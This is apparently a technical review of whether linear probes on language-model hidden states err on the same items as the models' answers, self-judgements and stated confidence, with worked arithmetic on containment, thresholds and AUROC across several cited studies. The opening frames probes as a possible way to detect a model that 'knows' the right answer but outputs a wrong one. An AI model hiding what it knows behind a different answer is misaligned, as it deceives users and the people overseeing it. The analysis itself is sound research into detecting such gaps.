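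The first kind would be the best evidence that a model "knows" the right answer but outputs a wrong one. Stephen Casper, a co-author, said in a December 2023 talk that it accounted for little of the disagreement. Usually at least one readout was uncertain.

On BoolQ and SciQ, the probe was wrong and the query right nearly as often as the reverse. This alone doesn't show how many exceptions to nesting there were, because when two methods have similar accuracy, the two kinds of disagreement must be almost equally common, however many there are. On BoolQ, the queries were right 61.8% of the time and the probes between 62.5% and 62.9%.

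BoolQ is also a poor test for these models. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) found that always giving the more common answer scores 62% on it. Neither the queries nor the probes did noticeably better than that, so many exceptions on BoolQ may be lucky guesses.

Casper attributed most of the probes' advantage in these experiments to calibration. The researchers trained each probe on many labelled examples but gave the model none before querying it. When they trained the model on examples from the same dataset, its answers became more accurate than the probe's. The probe then made more errors than the model, so its errors could not all be among the model's, which rules out strict nesting.

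Casper also stressed that the findings come from a few models and datasets. They show that a probe and an answer can disagree without deception, but they don't rule out deception in other cases.

### What an average of the two reveals

Liu and colleagues also took a weighted average of the probe's probabilities and the model's answer probabilities. On SciQ, GPT-J's probe was right on 88.6% of questions and the combination on 90.5%, so the combination was right on at least 1.9% of questions that the probe got wrong.

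When there are two possible answers, averaging the probe's and the query's probabilities can correct a probe error only if the query was right. For example, if the probe gives the correct answer a probability of 0.40 and the query gives it 0.30, any weighted average lies between those values, so it stays below 0.50 and the combination is still wrong.

Out of every 1,000 items, the probe was wrong on 114 and the combination on 95. The combination was therefore right on at least 19 of the items the probe got wrong (about 17%), so it shared at most 83% of the probe's errors.

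The true share of exceptions could be much higher. Averaging corrects an exception only if the query is confident enough to outweigh the probe. It can also introduce errors on items that the probe got right, and each new error offsets one correction in the net gain. If averaging corrected 60 of the probe's errors and introduced 41 new ones, the net gain would still be 19.

The bound holds for any choice of weights, even if the researchers chose them after seeing the test results. It assumes that the same probe, with the same 0.5 cut-off, produced both figures and that the answer key is right.

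The rest is arithmetic for the items in the test, but extending the result to other SciQ questions adds sampling error. If the test had 1,000 items, 19 exceptions among 114 probe errors would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 25% for this minimum share. Strict nesting therefore looks false for GPT-J's answers on SciQ, though the bound still allows fairly high containment.

### A model that always says YES

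Villuri and colleagues studied a cleaner case, in which the model's answers contain no information. They used 600 short logical arguments, covering 30 logical structures in 20 topics each. They showed the model each argument's premises twice, once with the true conclusion and once with an altered one that doesn't follow, giving 1,200 items. The model had to reply YES or NO to each.

Of the 600 false conclusions, 527 reverse the meaning of the true one, for instance by adding or removing a "not". Another 46 replace one person or thing with another from the premises. The remaining 27 swap the two halves of a statement, so that the application is tested and the module builds successfully instead of the other way round.

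Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, replied YES to all 1,200 items, so it scored exactly 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. The researchers always tested the probe on a logical structure that wasn't in its training data, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing structures.

The output margin between YES and NO ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, so the model's wrong answers don't show that it was hiding information. The model replies YES whenever the margin is above zero, and every margin was positive, including those for invalid conclusions. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

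Moving the cut-off therefore fixed most of the problem, raising accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers chose a single cut-off using 29 of the structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for each structure. The best cut-off was about 2.93 instead of 0. Placing it at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, worked just as well.

Earlier work found similar offsets in other models. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) estimates a model's offset from inputs with no content and subtracts it. This correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 43.9% to 73.9%. The same method reached only 55.9% on Villuri and colleagues' logic items, because the estimated offset varied widely with the choice of content-free input. For these items, the offset depends on the real content of the prompt.

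Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as using a new threshold. The average margin fell to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy rose to about 82%. The ranking of the items changed less. Its AUROC rose from 0.880 to 0.893 on the 1,120 items in this comparison, and the rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79.

Letting the model reason at length before answering raised its accuracy to 90.2%, well above the best threshold's 81%. Reasoning therefore seems to add information that the original margin lacked. The model's accuracy was then close to the probe's 89.8%, but similar accuracy doesn't show that the two erred on the same items.

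### Which probe errors are exceptions?

For the original YES answers, half of the overlap table follows from the design, because the answer is right on all 600 valid conclusions and wrong on all 600 invalid ones. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so it was wrong on about 122 items. Its errors on valid conclusions are exceptions, and those on invalid conclusions are shared errors.

Containment depends on how the 122 errors divide between the two classes, which Villuri and colleagues don't report. An even split would mean 61 exceptions and a containment of 50%, exactly chance. An even split is a reasonable guess, because logistic regression trained on equal numbers of valid and invalid conclusions tends to label about half of all items valid. But this may not hold on new logical structures, and a split of 100 to 22 would move containment to 82% or 18%, depending on which class had more errors.

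The probe was weakest on false conclusions that replace one person or thing with another, with an AUROC of about 0.76 to 0.81, compared with 0.985 for conclusions that reverse the meaning. The probe and the model's answer probabilities probably share errors most often on those replacements, though only 46 of the 600 invalid items are of this kind.

Even with the class split, answers with such an extreme offset would be weak evidence about whether the same items are difficult for the probe and the model. The corrected answers would make a better comparison. At 81% accuracy, they contain 228 errors to the probe's 122, and the published figures are consistent with any number of shared errors from 0 to 122.

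The probe also seems to rely partly on how plausible a conclusion sounds. When the researchers removed the premises, which are needed to judge whether the conclusion follows, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. Some of the probe's errors may therefore be on true conclusions that sound odd or false ones that sound natural. The model's answers could also rely on plausibility, which would produce shared errors even if the probe and the answers had no closer connection.

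### A full table for the 4-billion-parameter model

The larger Qwen3-4B doesn't have this bias, and the published figures are enough to work out how many errors it shared with a probe tested on unseen structures. The model answered 93.2% of the 1,200 items correctly and made 82 errors. The probe was right on 52 of those 82 items (63.4%), so both were wrong on the other 30. The probe was right on 95.0% of all items, so it made 60 errors in total, and the remaining 30 must be on items the model answered correctly.

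| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | 1,088 | 52 |
| **Probe wrong** | 30 | 30 |

The model's answer is wrong on 50% of the items the probe gets wrong (containment), far above the 7% expected by chance, and Loevinger's H is 0.46. The probe and the answer clearly tend to fail on the same items, but the overlap falls far short of strict nesting, which would require the answer to be wrong on all of the probe's errors.

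With only 60 probe errors, the 95% confidence interval for containment runs from about 38% to 62%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the items come from only 30 logical structures and errors on items with the same structure may be correlated. Still, no plausible correction would bring containment close to 100%.

Faulty labels are also unlikely to explain the exceptions. They could account for all 30 only if 30 items were mislabelled and the answer alone was actually wrong on each. The researchers had the false conclusions independently checked to see whether they were indeed invalid.

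A preference for YES can't explain the overlap either. The model answered YES 618 times, 18 more than the number of valid conclusions, so it must have accepted 50 invalid conclusions and rejected 32 valid ones. If its errors were otherwise unrelated to the probe's, the model would be wrong on 5% to 8% of the items the probe got wrong, depending on how many of those items were valid conclusions. That would be at most five shared errors, but there were 30.

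The probe's position may have increased the overlap. For this model, the probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, where it may detect the reply the model is about to give. Even so, half of the probe's errors fell outside the overlap.

These counts fit nested margins and shared difficulty equally well. In the earlier example, nested margins also gave a containment of 50%, well above chance. A logical conclusion either follows or doesn't, so these items have no natural distance from a boundary, which could have helped separate the two explanations.

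Using the probe's verdict whenever it disagrees with the model's answer would correct 52 errors and introduce 30, a net improvement of 1.8 percentage points. A method that could tell which of the two to trust on each item would get up to 30 more items right than the probe alone.

No table of overlapping probe and model errors is available for Qwen3-8B, and the scoring of its free-form answers can affect such a table. In 113 cases, the reply contained neither YES nor NO. Villuri and colleagues counted these replies as incorrect, which lowered accuracy from 93.7% among usable replies to 84.8% overall. Under that rule, every probe error on those 113 items would count as shared, even though the model gave no wrong answer on them.

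All these results concern conclusions that the researchers supplied. When models wrote their own conclusions, many of the incorrect ones were fragments, so they looked different from the correct ones. For the 4B model, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness under strict grading with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. Errors on a model's own answers may therefore overlap for reasons that have little to do with logic.

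### Other signals also correct some of the probe's errors

*Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) measures exceptions more directly. It compares several detectors of wrong answers, each based on a different signal from the model, and counts how many of one detector's errors another gets right. Detectors based on weaker signals got right between a third and a half of the items that the hidden-state detector got wrong. Containment, the share of the hidden-state detector's errors that a weaker detector also made, was therefore roughly 50% to 67%.

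The researchers set each detector's cut-off so that the number of answers it flagged equaled the number of wrong answers, similar to the matched cut-offs described earlier.

If the weaker detectors were right on more than half of all answers, unrelated errors would give a correction rate higher than a third to a half.

Combining the signals helped only modestly. On new sets of questions that needed a single step of lookup, AUROC rose by 0.016 to 0.021 over hidden states alone. The weaker signals correct many of the stronger detector's errors, but they also make many of their own, and the combined detector has to select which signal to use.

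### Rewording the question changes the answer's errors

Villuri and colleagues also tested how much the offset depends on the prompt. They gave five models the same logic items with different phrasings, answer words and option orders. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was near 50%, even when the margin ranked the items well.

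The ranking changed much less across prompts than the accuracy did. Correcting the threshold reduced the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's accuracy across prompts from 0.107 to 0.022. The same hidden-state errors could therefore appear nested within the answer errors under one prompt but not under another.

Meaningless answer labels caused a different failure. When Qwen3-4B had to reply "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, so almost every invalid conclusion scored higher than almost every valid one. With a threshold in the middle, such a model would give the wrong letter on nearly every item, so it would share nearly all the probe's errors simply because it was wrong so often.

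A misleading context can cause more errors in a model's answers without causing more in a probe's. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most of their models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%. A simple preference for one answer doesn't explain the drop, because they had already adjusted the cut-off so that the model gave each answer equally often.

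The probe used no labels in training. It looks for a direction in the hidden states that gives a statement and its negation opposite verdicts, with probabilities that add up to 1. Its accuracy was 83.8% on the misleading prompts, compared with 82.1% without the misleading examples. Items that only the answer got wrong therefore outnumbered items that only the probe got wrong by 12.9 percentage points instead of 1.7. The misleading examples made the answers worse without making the probe worse overall, which is hard to explain if the answer is just the probe's verdict plus a fixed amount of noise.

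### Three reasons for uninformative answers

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are no better than chance. Each has different consequences for the overlap.

In the first, which they call miscalibration, the output margin ranks items well but the threshold is in the wrong place. Containment then depends on how the probe's errors divide between the classes. Qwen3-0.6B's logic answers are the clearest case of miscalibration.

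In the second case, misalignment, the probe does well but the margin's AUROC is about 0.5, so no new threshold can help. The hidden states contain the right verdict, but the model's final step doesn't use it. If the answers are effectively guesses, they should be right on about half of the probe's errors.

In the third case, absence, neither the probe nor the margin ranks items much better than chance. Both make many errors, and each can reliably correct few of the other's.

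The maze task, in which an ant follows directions on a grid, tested whether the method could detect the absence of a signal. Every false end position was the true end of some other path, so the position alone did not reveal whether it was correct. On paths of four to six moves, Qwen3-0.6B's probe and margin were both close to chance. On paths of two or three moves, the probe reached 0.704 and the margin 0.587.

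The shorter paths are a mixed case. The model still replied YES every time, so there was an offset, but correcting it would recover little accuracy because the margin was weak. The probe extracted information that the margin mostly lacked. The offset mattered more for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. On the maze task, its margin had an AUROC of 0.799, and a new threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

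On the logic items, the gap in AUROC between probe and margin shrank from 0.076 for the 0.6B model to 0.010 for the 4B model and 0.008 for the 8B model. But a small gap doesn't mean the errors are the same. Half of the 4B model's probe errors were exceptions to its free-form answers.

The study used artificial problems in English and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues note that they haven't tested whether probes outperform margins in the same way on natural questions with less certain labels.

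### Could an offset explain the 2023 results on CREAK?

Querying GPT-J gave the correct answer on only 50.4% of the CREAK claims. The model may have labeled nearly every claim true, as Qwen3-0.6B did with conclusions, or its output probabilities may have contained little information about which claims were true.

GPT-J's result of 50.4% matches the score it would get by calling every claim true in the development set of *CREAK* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which has 691 true claims and 680 false ones. But Liu and colleagues describe their data as the test split, which has 707 true claims and 664 false ones, so the same strategy would score 51.6%. Random guessing on either set would also usually score within a percentage point or two of 50%, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

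Burns and colleagues provide better evidence from GPT-J. They tested it on ten datasets, not including CREAK, before and after moving the threshold so that the model gave each answer equally often. They also trained a probe with labels on each dataset. The table shows average accuracy for GPT-J and three other models that generate text. The last column shows the share of the accuracy gap between the original answers and the probe that the new threshold closed.

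| Model | Original answers | Balanced threshold | Probe with labels | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 53.2% | 56.0% | 78.1% | 11% |
| T5 | 55.4% | 58.8% | 84.6% | 12% |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8% | 80.4% | 89.8% | 28% |
| T0 | 87.9% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 100% |

T0 is a special case because its developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The threshold explains only a small part of the gap for GPT-J but, by the same measure, about 78% of the gap for Qwen3-0.6B on the logic items.

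An offset is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for GPT-J's poor answers in general, but it could be on CREAK, since offsets vary so much between prompts. The AUROC of GPT-J's output margin on the CREAK claims would help test this, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. A value near 0.5 would mean the margin contained little information, while a value near Qwen3-0.6B's 0.887 would point to an offset.

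If the answers are wrong half the time, a containment of about 50% on CREAK would be no evidence that the probe and the query fail for related reasons.

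## Do probes and self-judgements err on the same answers?

Studies that ask models whether their own answers are correct give mixed evidence on whether probes err on the same answers. Two studies from 2026 give reasons to expect that probes and self-judgements often fail together. A third found a set of questions on which probes did well while self-judgement was no better than chance. All three mostly report how well each readout ranks answers rather than the number of exceptions, so they give only indirect evidence about containment.

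### Correct but rejected, wrong but endorsed

Lu tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems and on questions about which actor played a film character. Each model answered each question eight times, and Lu took the pairs described earlier, each with one correct and one wrong answer, from these responses. Lu kept a pair only if the model gave a confident verdict on both answers.

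Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the film questions divide like this:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer correct** | 927 | 1,853 |
| **Answer wrong** | 293 | 2,487 |

The self-judgement is wrong on all 2,146 conflict items, which consist of 1,853 correct answers that the model rejected and 293 wrong answers that it endorsed. This is the largest number of conflict items for any combination of model and domain. The smallest is 249, for OLMo-3-7B on films.

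Some models leaned towards Yes and others towards No. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 84% of the maths answers in its sample, but Llama-3.1-8B endorsed only 22% of its film answers and Qwen2.5-14B only 19%. A threshold offset can therefore make a model either too lenient or too strict.

Conflict items can show which property a probe tracks. A score that tracks correctness should rank correct answers the model rejected above wrong answers it endorsed, while a score that tracks the model's verdict should rank them the other way round. An AUROC of 0.3 for the first ordering is an AUROC of 0.7 for the reverse. On most other items the two properties agree, so a probe that detects the model's verdict can easily be mistaken for one that detects correctness.

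### How a reversed ranking produces shared errors

Suppose a probe gives a wrong answer that the model endorsed a higher score than a correct answer that the model rejected. If the cut-off lies between the two scores, the probe accepts the wrong answer and rejects the correct one, as the model did. If the cut-off lies above or below both scores, the probe still makes one of these two errors. The probe and the model therefore share at least one error on every such pair, wherever the cut-off is.

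The AUROC also limits the probe's accuracy on these items. Suppose we draw one correct but rejected answer and one wrong but endorsed answer at random. If the probe classifies both correctly, it must have ranked them correctly. So the share of correct but rejected answers that it classifies correctly, multiplied by the same share for wrong but endorsed answers, can't exceed the AUROC. With an AUROC of 0.22, a probe that is right on half of the first group can be right on at most 44% of the second.

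This measures how many of the self-judgement's errors the probe repeats. Containment concerns how many of the probe's errors the self-judgement shares, so it also depends on how often the probe fails on answers the model judged correctly.

### Three directions from four averages

Lu did not train classifiers in the usual way. The study takes the average hidden state of each of the four groups of answers and subtracts these averages to get directions:

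- **Mixed direction:** correct and endorsed answers minus wrong and rejected ones.
- **Self-judgement direction:** endorsed answers minus rejected ones, calculated separately for correct and wrong answers and then averaged.
- **Correctness direction:** correct answers minus wrong ones, calculated separately for endorsed and rejected answers and then averaged.

The mixed direction is the sum of the other two. It resembles the direction a probe would learn from data in which the model's verdicts are nearly always right. An answer's score on a direction is the sum of its hidden-state values weighted by that direction, with no cut-off.

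Lu computed the mixed direction in one domain and tested it in the other. In 256 of 280 combinations of model, layer and direction of transfer, it ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that the model rejected.

The result was the same with a simpler direction, the average correct answer minus the average wrong one. This direction uses no self-judgement labels, so it is the closest of these tests to an ordinary correctness probe. It ranked the wrong but endorsed answers higher in all eight transfers between domains, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for that reversed order.

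### Results within and across domains

The next table gives AUROCs on conflict items, averaged over the middle and later layers. The correctness columns show how well the correctness direction ranks correct answers above wrong ones, so values below 0.5 mean it usually ranks wrong answers higher. The self-judgement columns show how well the self-judgement direction ranks endorsed answers above rejected ones.

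| Answers tested | Model | Correctness, same domain | Correctness, other domain | Self-judgement, same domain | Self-judgement, other domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.476 | 0.368 | 0.649 | 0.670 |
| Maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.693 | 0.434 | 0.652 | 0.572 |
| Maths | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.395 | 0.215 | 0.743 | 0.781 |
| Maths | OLMo-3-7B | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.899 | 0.776 |
| Films | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.483 | 0.300 | 0.723 | 0.750 |
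| Films | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.915 | 0.823 |
| Films | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.352 | 0.286 | 0.758 | 0.708 |
| Films | OLMo-3-7B | 0.315 | 0.167 | 0.867 | 0.928 |

Lu tested each direction on questions from the same domain that were not used to compute it. The self-judgement direction ranked the answers as expected in all eight cases. The correctness direction did so only for Llama-3.1-8B on maths. Its score was below 0.5 in the other seven cases, though two of those scores were too close to 0.5 to rule out chance.

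When tested across domains, the correctness direction scored below 0.5 in all eight cases, and seven of those results are unlikely to be due to chance. Even Llama-3.1-8B's successful result on maths disappeared when the direction came from film questions. The self-judgement direction scored above 0.5 in every case.

Lu also applied the maths and film directions to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and to TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often answer with misconceptions. Here the models judged answers that Lu supplied. The self-judgement direction scored between 0.544 and 0.823 in the 16 tests, and the correctness direction scored between 0.206 and 0.487.

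### Why a correctness direction can follow the verdict

An invented example with only two numbers per hidden state shows how a direction computed from correct and wrong answers can rank them backwards, even in its own domain.

| Answer | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, endorsed | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong, endorsed | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Correct, rejected | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong, rejected | −4 | −1 | −5 |

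The average correct answer is (1, 1) and the average wrong answer is (−1, −1). Subtracting them gives a direction that weights both numbers equally, so the score is proportional to their sum. The first number mostly reflects the model's verdict and varies more than the second, so the wrong but endorsed answer scores above the correct but rejected one.

But the second number alone separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly. A logistic regression with enough conflict items in its training data could learn to give the first number no weight, which a difference between averages can't do. Lu's results therefore don't show that the hidden states lack information about correctness, or that every probe trained on correctness labels would repeat the model's misjudgements. This is their main weakness as evidence for shared errors.

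The real directions do contain some information about correctness. Lu fitted a regression to the scores of all four groups, allowing for differences between questions. For Llama-3.1-8B's correctness direction, computed on maths and tested on films, the coefficients imply these average scores, in standard deviations from each question's baseline:

- correct and endorsed: 0.68
- wrong but endorsed: 0.43
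- correct but rejected: −0.26
- wrong and rejected: −0.85

The order of the groups is the same in all eight transfers. Among answers with the same verdict, correct ones score higher on average, but average scores differ more by verdict than by correctness. With a cut-off at zero, the probe and the self-judgement would both be wrong about the typical answer in each conflict group and both right about the typical answer in the other two groups. If individual answers followed these averages closely, containment would be high.

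### Could something else explain the reversal?

To check whether the model's verdict depended only on how probable or how long the answer was, Lu removed the part of each score that these two properties predicted. The self-judgement direction still had a higher AUROC than the correctness direction in all eight transfers, by 0.180 to 0.751. Random directions and shuffled labels produced average differences close to zero.

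Shared difficulty is a more serious alternative, since a hard question might cause both readouts to err. To test this, Lu recomputed the directions from differences between two answers to the same question, which cancels anything the question adds equally to both. The advantage of the self-judgement direction remained, at 0.130 to 0.748. Differences between questions therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the plausibility of a particular answer still could, because a plausible wrong name might cause both the probe and the model to err.

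A correct answer mislabeled as wrong could also look like a high-scoring wrong answer that the model endorsed. Removing the 159 film questions with more than one listed actor changed the difference between the two AUROCs by at most 0.030. This check would miss some grading errors, such as marking the right name wrong because of an unexpected spelling.

Many of OLMo-3-7B's misjudgements fell on different answers when the reply format changed. On TruthfulQA with Yes and No as replies, it confidently rejected 448 true answers and endorsed 84 false ones. With X and Y as replies, averaged over both meanings of the letters, it rejected 102 true answers and endorsed 318 false ones. The self-judgement direction still outperformed the correctness direction with X and Y, but any figure for containment would probably change.

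### Why the sample can't show how common shared errors are

Lu's sample leaves out questions that a model always answers correctly and questions that it always gets wrong, including those where it keeps repeating a misconception. For Qwen2.5-7B, 1,101 of 17,856 film questions yielded both a correct and a wrong answer, and 912 of those remained after the confidence filter.

The even split between correct and wrong answers can also distort the error rate. In the maths sample, Qwen2.5-7B rejected 7% of its correct answers and endorsed 75% of its wrong ones, so its self-judgement was wrong on 41% of answers. If the model answered 90% of questions correctly and rejected and endorsed answers at the same rates, its self-judgement would be wrong on only about 14%. Those rates would probably change too, since the questions left out of the sample are easier or harder than those kept.

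The confidence filter seems to matter less for which direction performs better. The self-judgement direction outperformed the correctness direction in 252 of 280 combinations when Lu filtered individual answers at the usual threshold, and in 228 of 280 with uncertain verdicts included.

### A probe trained on the verdict

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested a less selective set of answers. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 questions from the TriviaQA dataset and got 75.5% right. The researchers showed the model each answer and asked whether it was correct. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so about nine in ten of its misjudgements were wrong answers that it accepted.

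As in the earlier always-Yes example, the chance level of containment therefore differs between wrong and correct answers. If the probe's errors were otherwise unrelated to the model's, the model would also make about 68% of the probe's errors on wrong answers but 2% of those on correct answers.

The team trained a linear probe on hidden states at the line break just after the answer, before the model had read the request to check it. The probe predicted the model's later verdict on its answer with an AUROC of 0.986. The best prediction from other signals used the model's stated confidence, the probability of the answer and whether the answer was correct, and reached 0.908. On wrong answers alone, the probe reached 0.958 in one analysis and 0.892 in another.

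This is strong evidence that the model has largely settled its verdict before the question is asked. But Kumaran and colleagues trained the probe on the model's verdicts, not on whether its answers were correct. Whenever the model endorsed a wrong answer, the training label was "Yes". The probe was therefore trained to reproduce the model's misjudgements, so its success doesn't show that a probe trained on correctness would repeat them.

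The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the output margin between Yes and No, but at only 0.46 with correctness. The model's own yes/no verdict correlates with correctness at about 0.44, as inferred from the endorsement rates, so the probe predicts correctness about as well as the verdict does.

There is also causal evidence that self-judgements draw on this part of the network. When the researchers replaced the answer in the prompt with uninformative average values, the model lost almost all of its ability to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original layer-30 hidden state at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing the same hidden state from an otherwise normal run had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

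A correctness probe at the line break would thus read a hidden state that can also drive the model's self-judgement. If the model's evaluation in that state is mistaken, the probe and the self-judgement could both be wrong as a result. The probe might still avoid the error by using other information in the state.

The pattern also held for Qwen2.5-7B, which endorsed 95% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The verdict probe scored 0.961, compared with 0.860 for the other signals.

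### The nearest probes to one trained on correctness

The appendices to Kumaran and colleagues' paper include no probe trained to predict whether the first answer was correct. The closest probe predicts whether a second answer, which the model gives after checking the first, is correct. Its AUROC was 0.891 over all questions.

The labels for the two answers are very similar. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, and the published McNemar statistic implies that correctness changed on only about 350 of the 7,227 questions. The AUROC therefore suggests that a probe at this position could predict first-answer correctness fairly well. But it is little evidence about the questions where correctness changed, because most of those are wrong first answers that the model then corrected, and this probe would have learned to label them "correct".

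Another probe predicted how many of 20 sampled answers would match the answer key. Its weights were almost perpendicular to those of the verdict probe. Scores from perpendicular directions can still be correlated, so this is weak evidence that the two probes would err on different answers.

Another result suggests more clearly that the hidden state contains information the verdict leaves out. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.614. This was modestly better than the model's confidence, the probability of its answer and the strength of its verdict combined, which gave 0.475, no better than guessing.

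Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma wrong answers written by GPT-4o. Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of those from an unrelated subject. It endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions. GPT-4o's answers could also be used to test whether nested margins explain the overlap. If they do, a correctness probe's errors should become rare sooner than Gemma's as the answers become more obviously wrong.

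### When probes work and self-judgement fails

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, provide the best evidence that probes can avoid the errors of self-judgement. They ran correct and incorrect answers from existing datasets through models, then trained probes to predict the correctness labels. For comparison, they asked each model whether each answer was correct and recorded the probability of "Yes".

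On TruthfulQA, probes for four models reached AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.94, while the models' self-judged probabilities reached only 0.44 to 0.64. Two of the four models are versions of GPT-2, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, so their poor self-judgements aren't surprising. Qwen2-7B is a fairer test because it was.

The table compares Qwen2-7B's self-judged probability with a simple supervised classifier on four datasets. The classifier reduces an answer's hidden state to a few dimensions and compares it with the averages for correct and incorrect answers.

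| Dataset | Self-judged probability | Supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 |

In a separate comparison in the same paper, Qwen2-7B's self-judgement AUROC on TruthfulQA is 0.64 instead of 0.477. Both values are far below the supervised result.

An AUROC of 0.929 means that, given one correct and one incorrect answer, the classifier ranks them in the wrong order about 7% of the time. The self-judged probability does so about 52% of the time. The classifier is therefore right and the self-judgement wrong on at least 45% of pairs, so the classifier does not merely reproduce the self-judgement.

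However, the AUROCs don't show whether the 7% of pairs that the classifier misorders are all among the 52% that the self-judgement misorders, so strict nesting remains possible. They also don't show whether one method's few misordered pairs on the three standard datasets are all among the other's.

Cho and colleagues attribute the gap on TruthfulQA to misconceptions that the model confidently asserts, but excessive doubt about true answers may also contribute. In Lu's Yes/No test on TruthfulQA, all four models confidently rejected true answers more often than they confidently endorsed false ones. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, rejected 401 true answers and endorsed 147 false ones.

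### Does the training domain reconcile the results?

An obvious explanation is that Cho and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same dataset, while many of Lu's tests used probes trained on a different domain. Probes can fail on data unlike their training data. Those that Cho and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA averaged only 0.39 to 0.66 on SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA.

Some probes also ranked answers backwards. On HaluEval, a dataset of factual and fabricated answers, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, although probes trained on HaluEval scored almost perfectly. A probe can therefore score below chance in a new domain because the correctness direction has changed, not necessarily because it follows the model's verdict.

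But the training domain can't be the whole explanation. In Lu's results, computing the correctness direction in the same domain raised its average AUROC on conflict items from 0.30 to 0.42, which is still below chance.

The choice of test items probably explains more. Lu's figures in the table above cover only conflict items, while Cho and colleagues tested all their items together. In the film sample for Qwen2.5-7B, the model rejected 16% of correct answers and endorsed 41% of wrong ones. If we pair a random correct answer with a random wrong one, both are conflict items only about 6% of the time. A probe could misorder every such pair and still have an overall AUROC of 0.94. Across Lu's eight samples, these pairs make up 5% to 18% of the total.

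This arithmetic may not explain TruthfulQA, where Qwen2-7B's self-judgement was at chance. Suppose the model endorsed half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. A quarter of all pairs would then consist of two conflict items. The classifier misordered 7% of all pairs, so it could have misordered at most 28% of these and must have ordered at least 72% correctly, contrary to Lu's pattern. If the model instead endorsed 95% of both correct and wrong answers, fewer than 5% of pairs would consist of two conflict items, and the classifier could have misordered them all. The endorsement rates would show which case is closer.

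The source of the answers may matter too. Lu computed the directions from answers that the models had written, whereas Cho and colleagues used answers from datasets. Gemma endorsed its own wrong answers more often than even plausible wrong answers from GPT-4o, so a model's own mistakes may be especially hard to detect. Correct and incorrect dataset answers may also differ in style. Cho and colleagues found that answer length alone had an AUROC of only 0.54 on TruthfulQA, but a classifier given the full wording would be a stronger test.

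The most useful next experiment would be to train an ordinary logistic regression on correctness labels within each domain, with conflict items in the training data, and test it on each of Lu's four groups. An AUROC well above 0.5 on held-out conflict items would suggest that the reversed rankings came from subtracting averages. If the rankings stayed reversed, the case for shared errors would be much stronger. With a cut-off, researchers could then count the exceptions among the answers that the model judged correctly.

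## Does stated confidence correct any of the probe's errors?

Several studies from 2026 tested both a probe and the model's stated confidence, and the probe usually ranked answers at least as well as stated confidence did. That doesn't show whether stated confidence is ever right where the probe is wrong. Combining the two tests this more directly, but the result depends on which readout researchers use as the baseline.

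### Which improvement would be evidence?

An improvement over the report alone can occur however much the probe's and the report's errors overlap. In the earlier example, with 100 probe errors and 250 report errors, following the probe cuts the errors from 250 to 100 whether the report repeats all of the probe's errors or none.

An improvement over the probe alone is better evidence that stated confidence corrects some of the probe's errors. If the errors are strictly nested, the probe is right whenever the two verdicts differ, so no rule for choosing between them can beat it. The minimum number of exceptions to nesting given earlier for GPT-J's answers came from such a comparison.

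Most studies measure improvement in AUROC, which depends on scores instead of verdicts. A report can improve the ranking without correcting a single verdict, as in this invented example:

| Answer | Probe | Stated confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.65 |
| B (correct) | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| C (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| D (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

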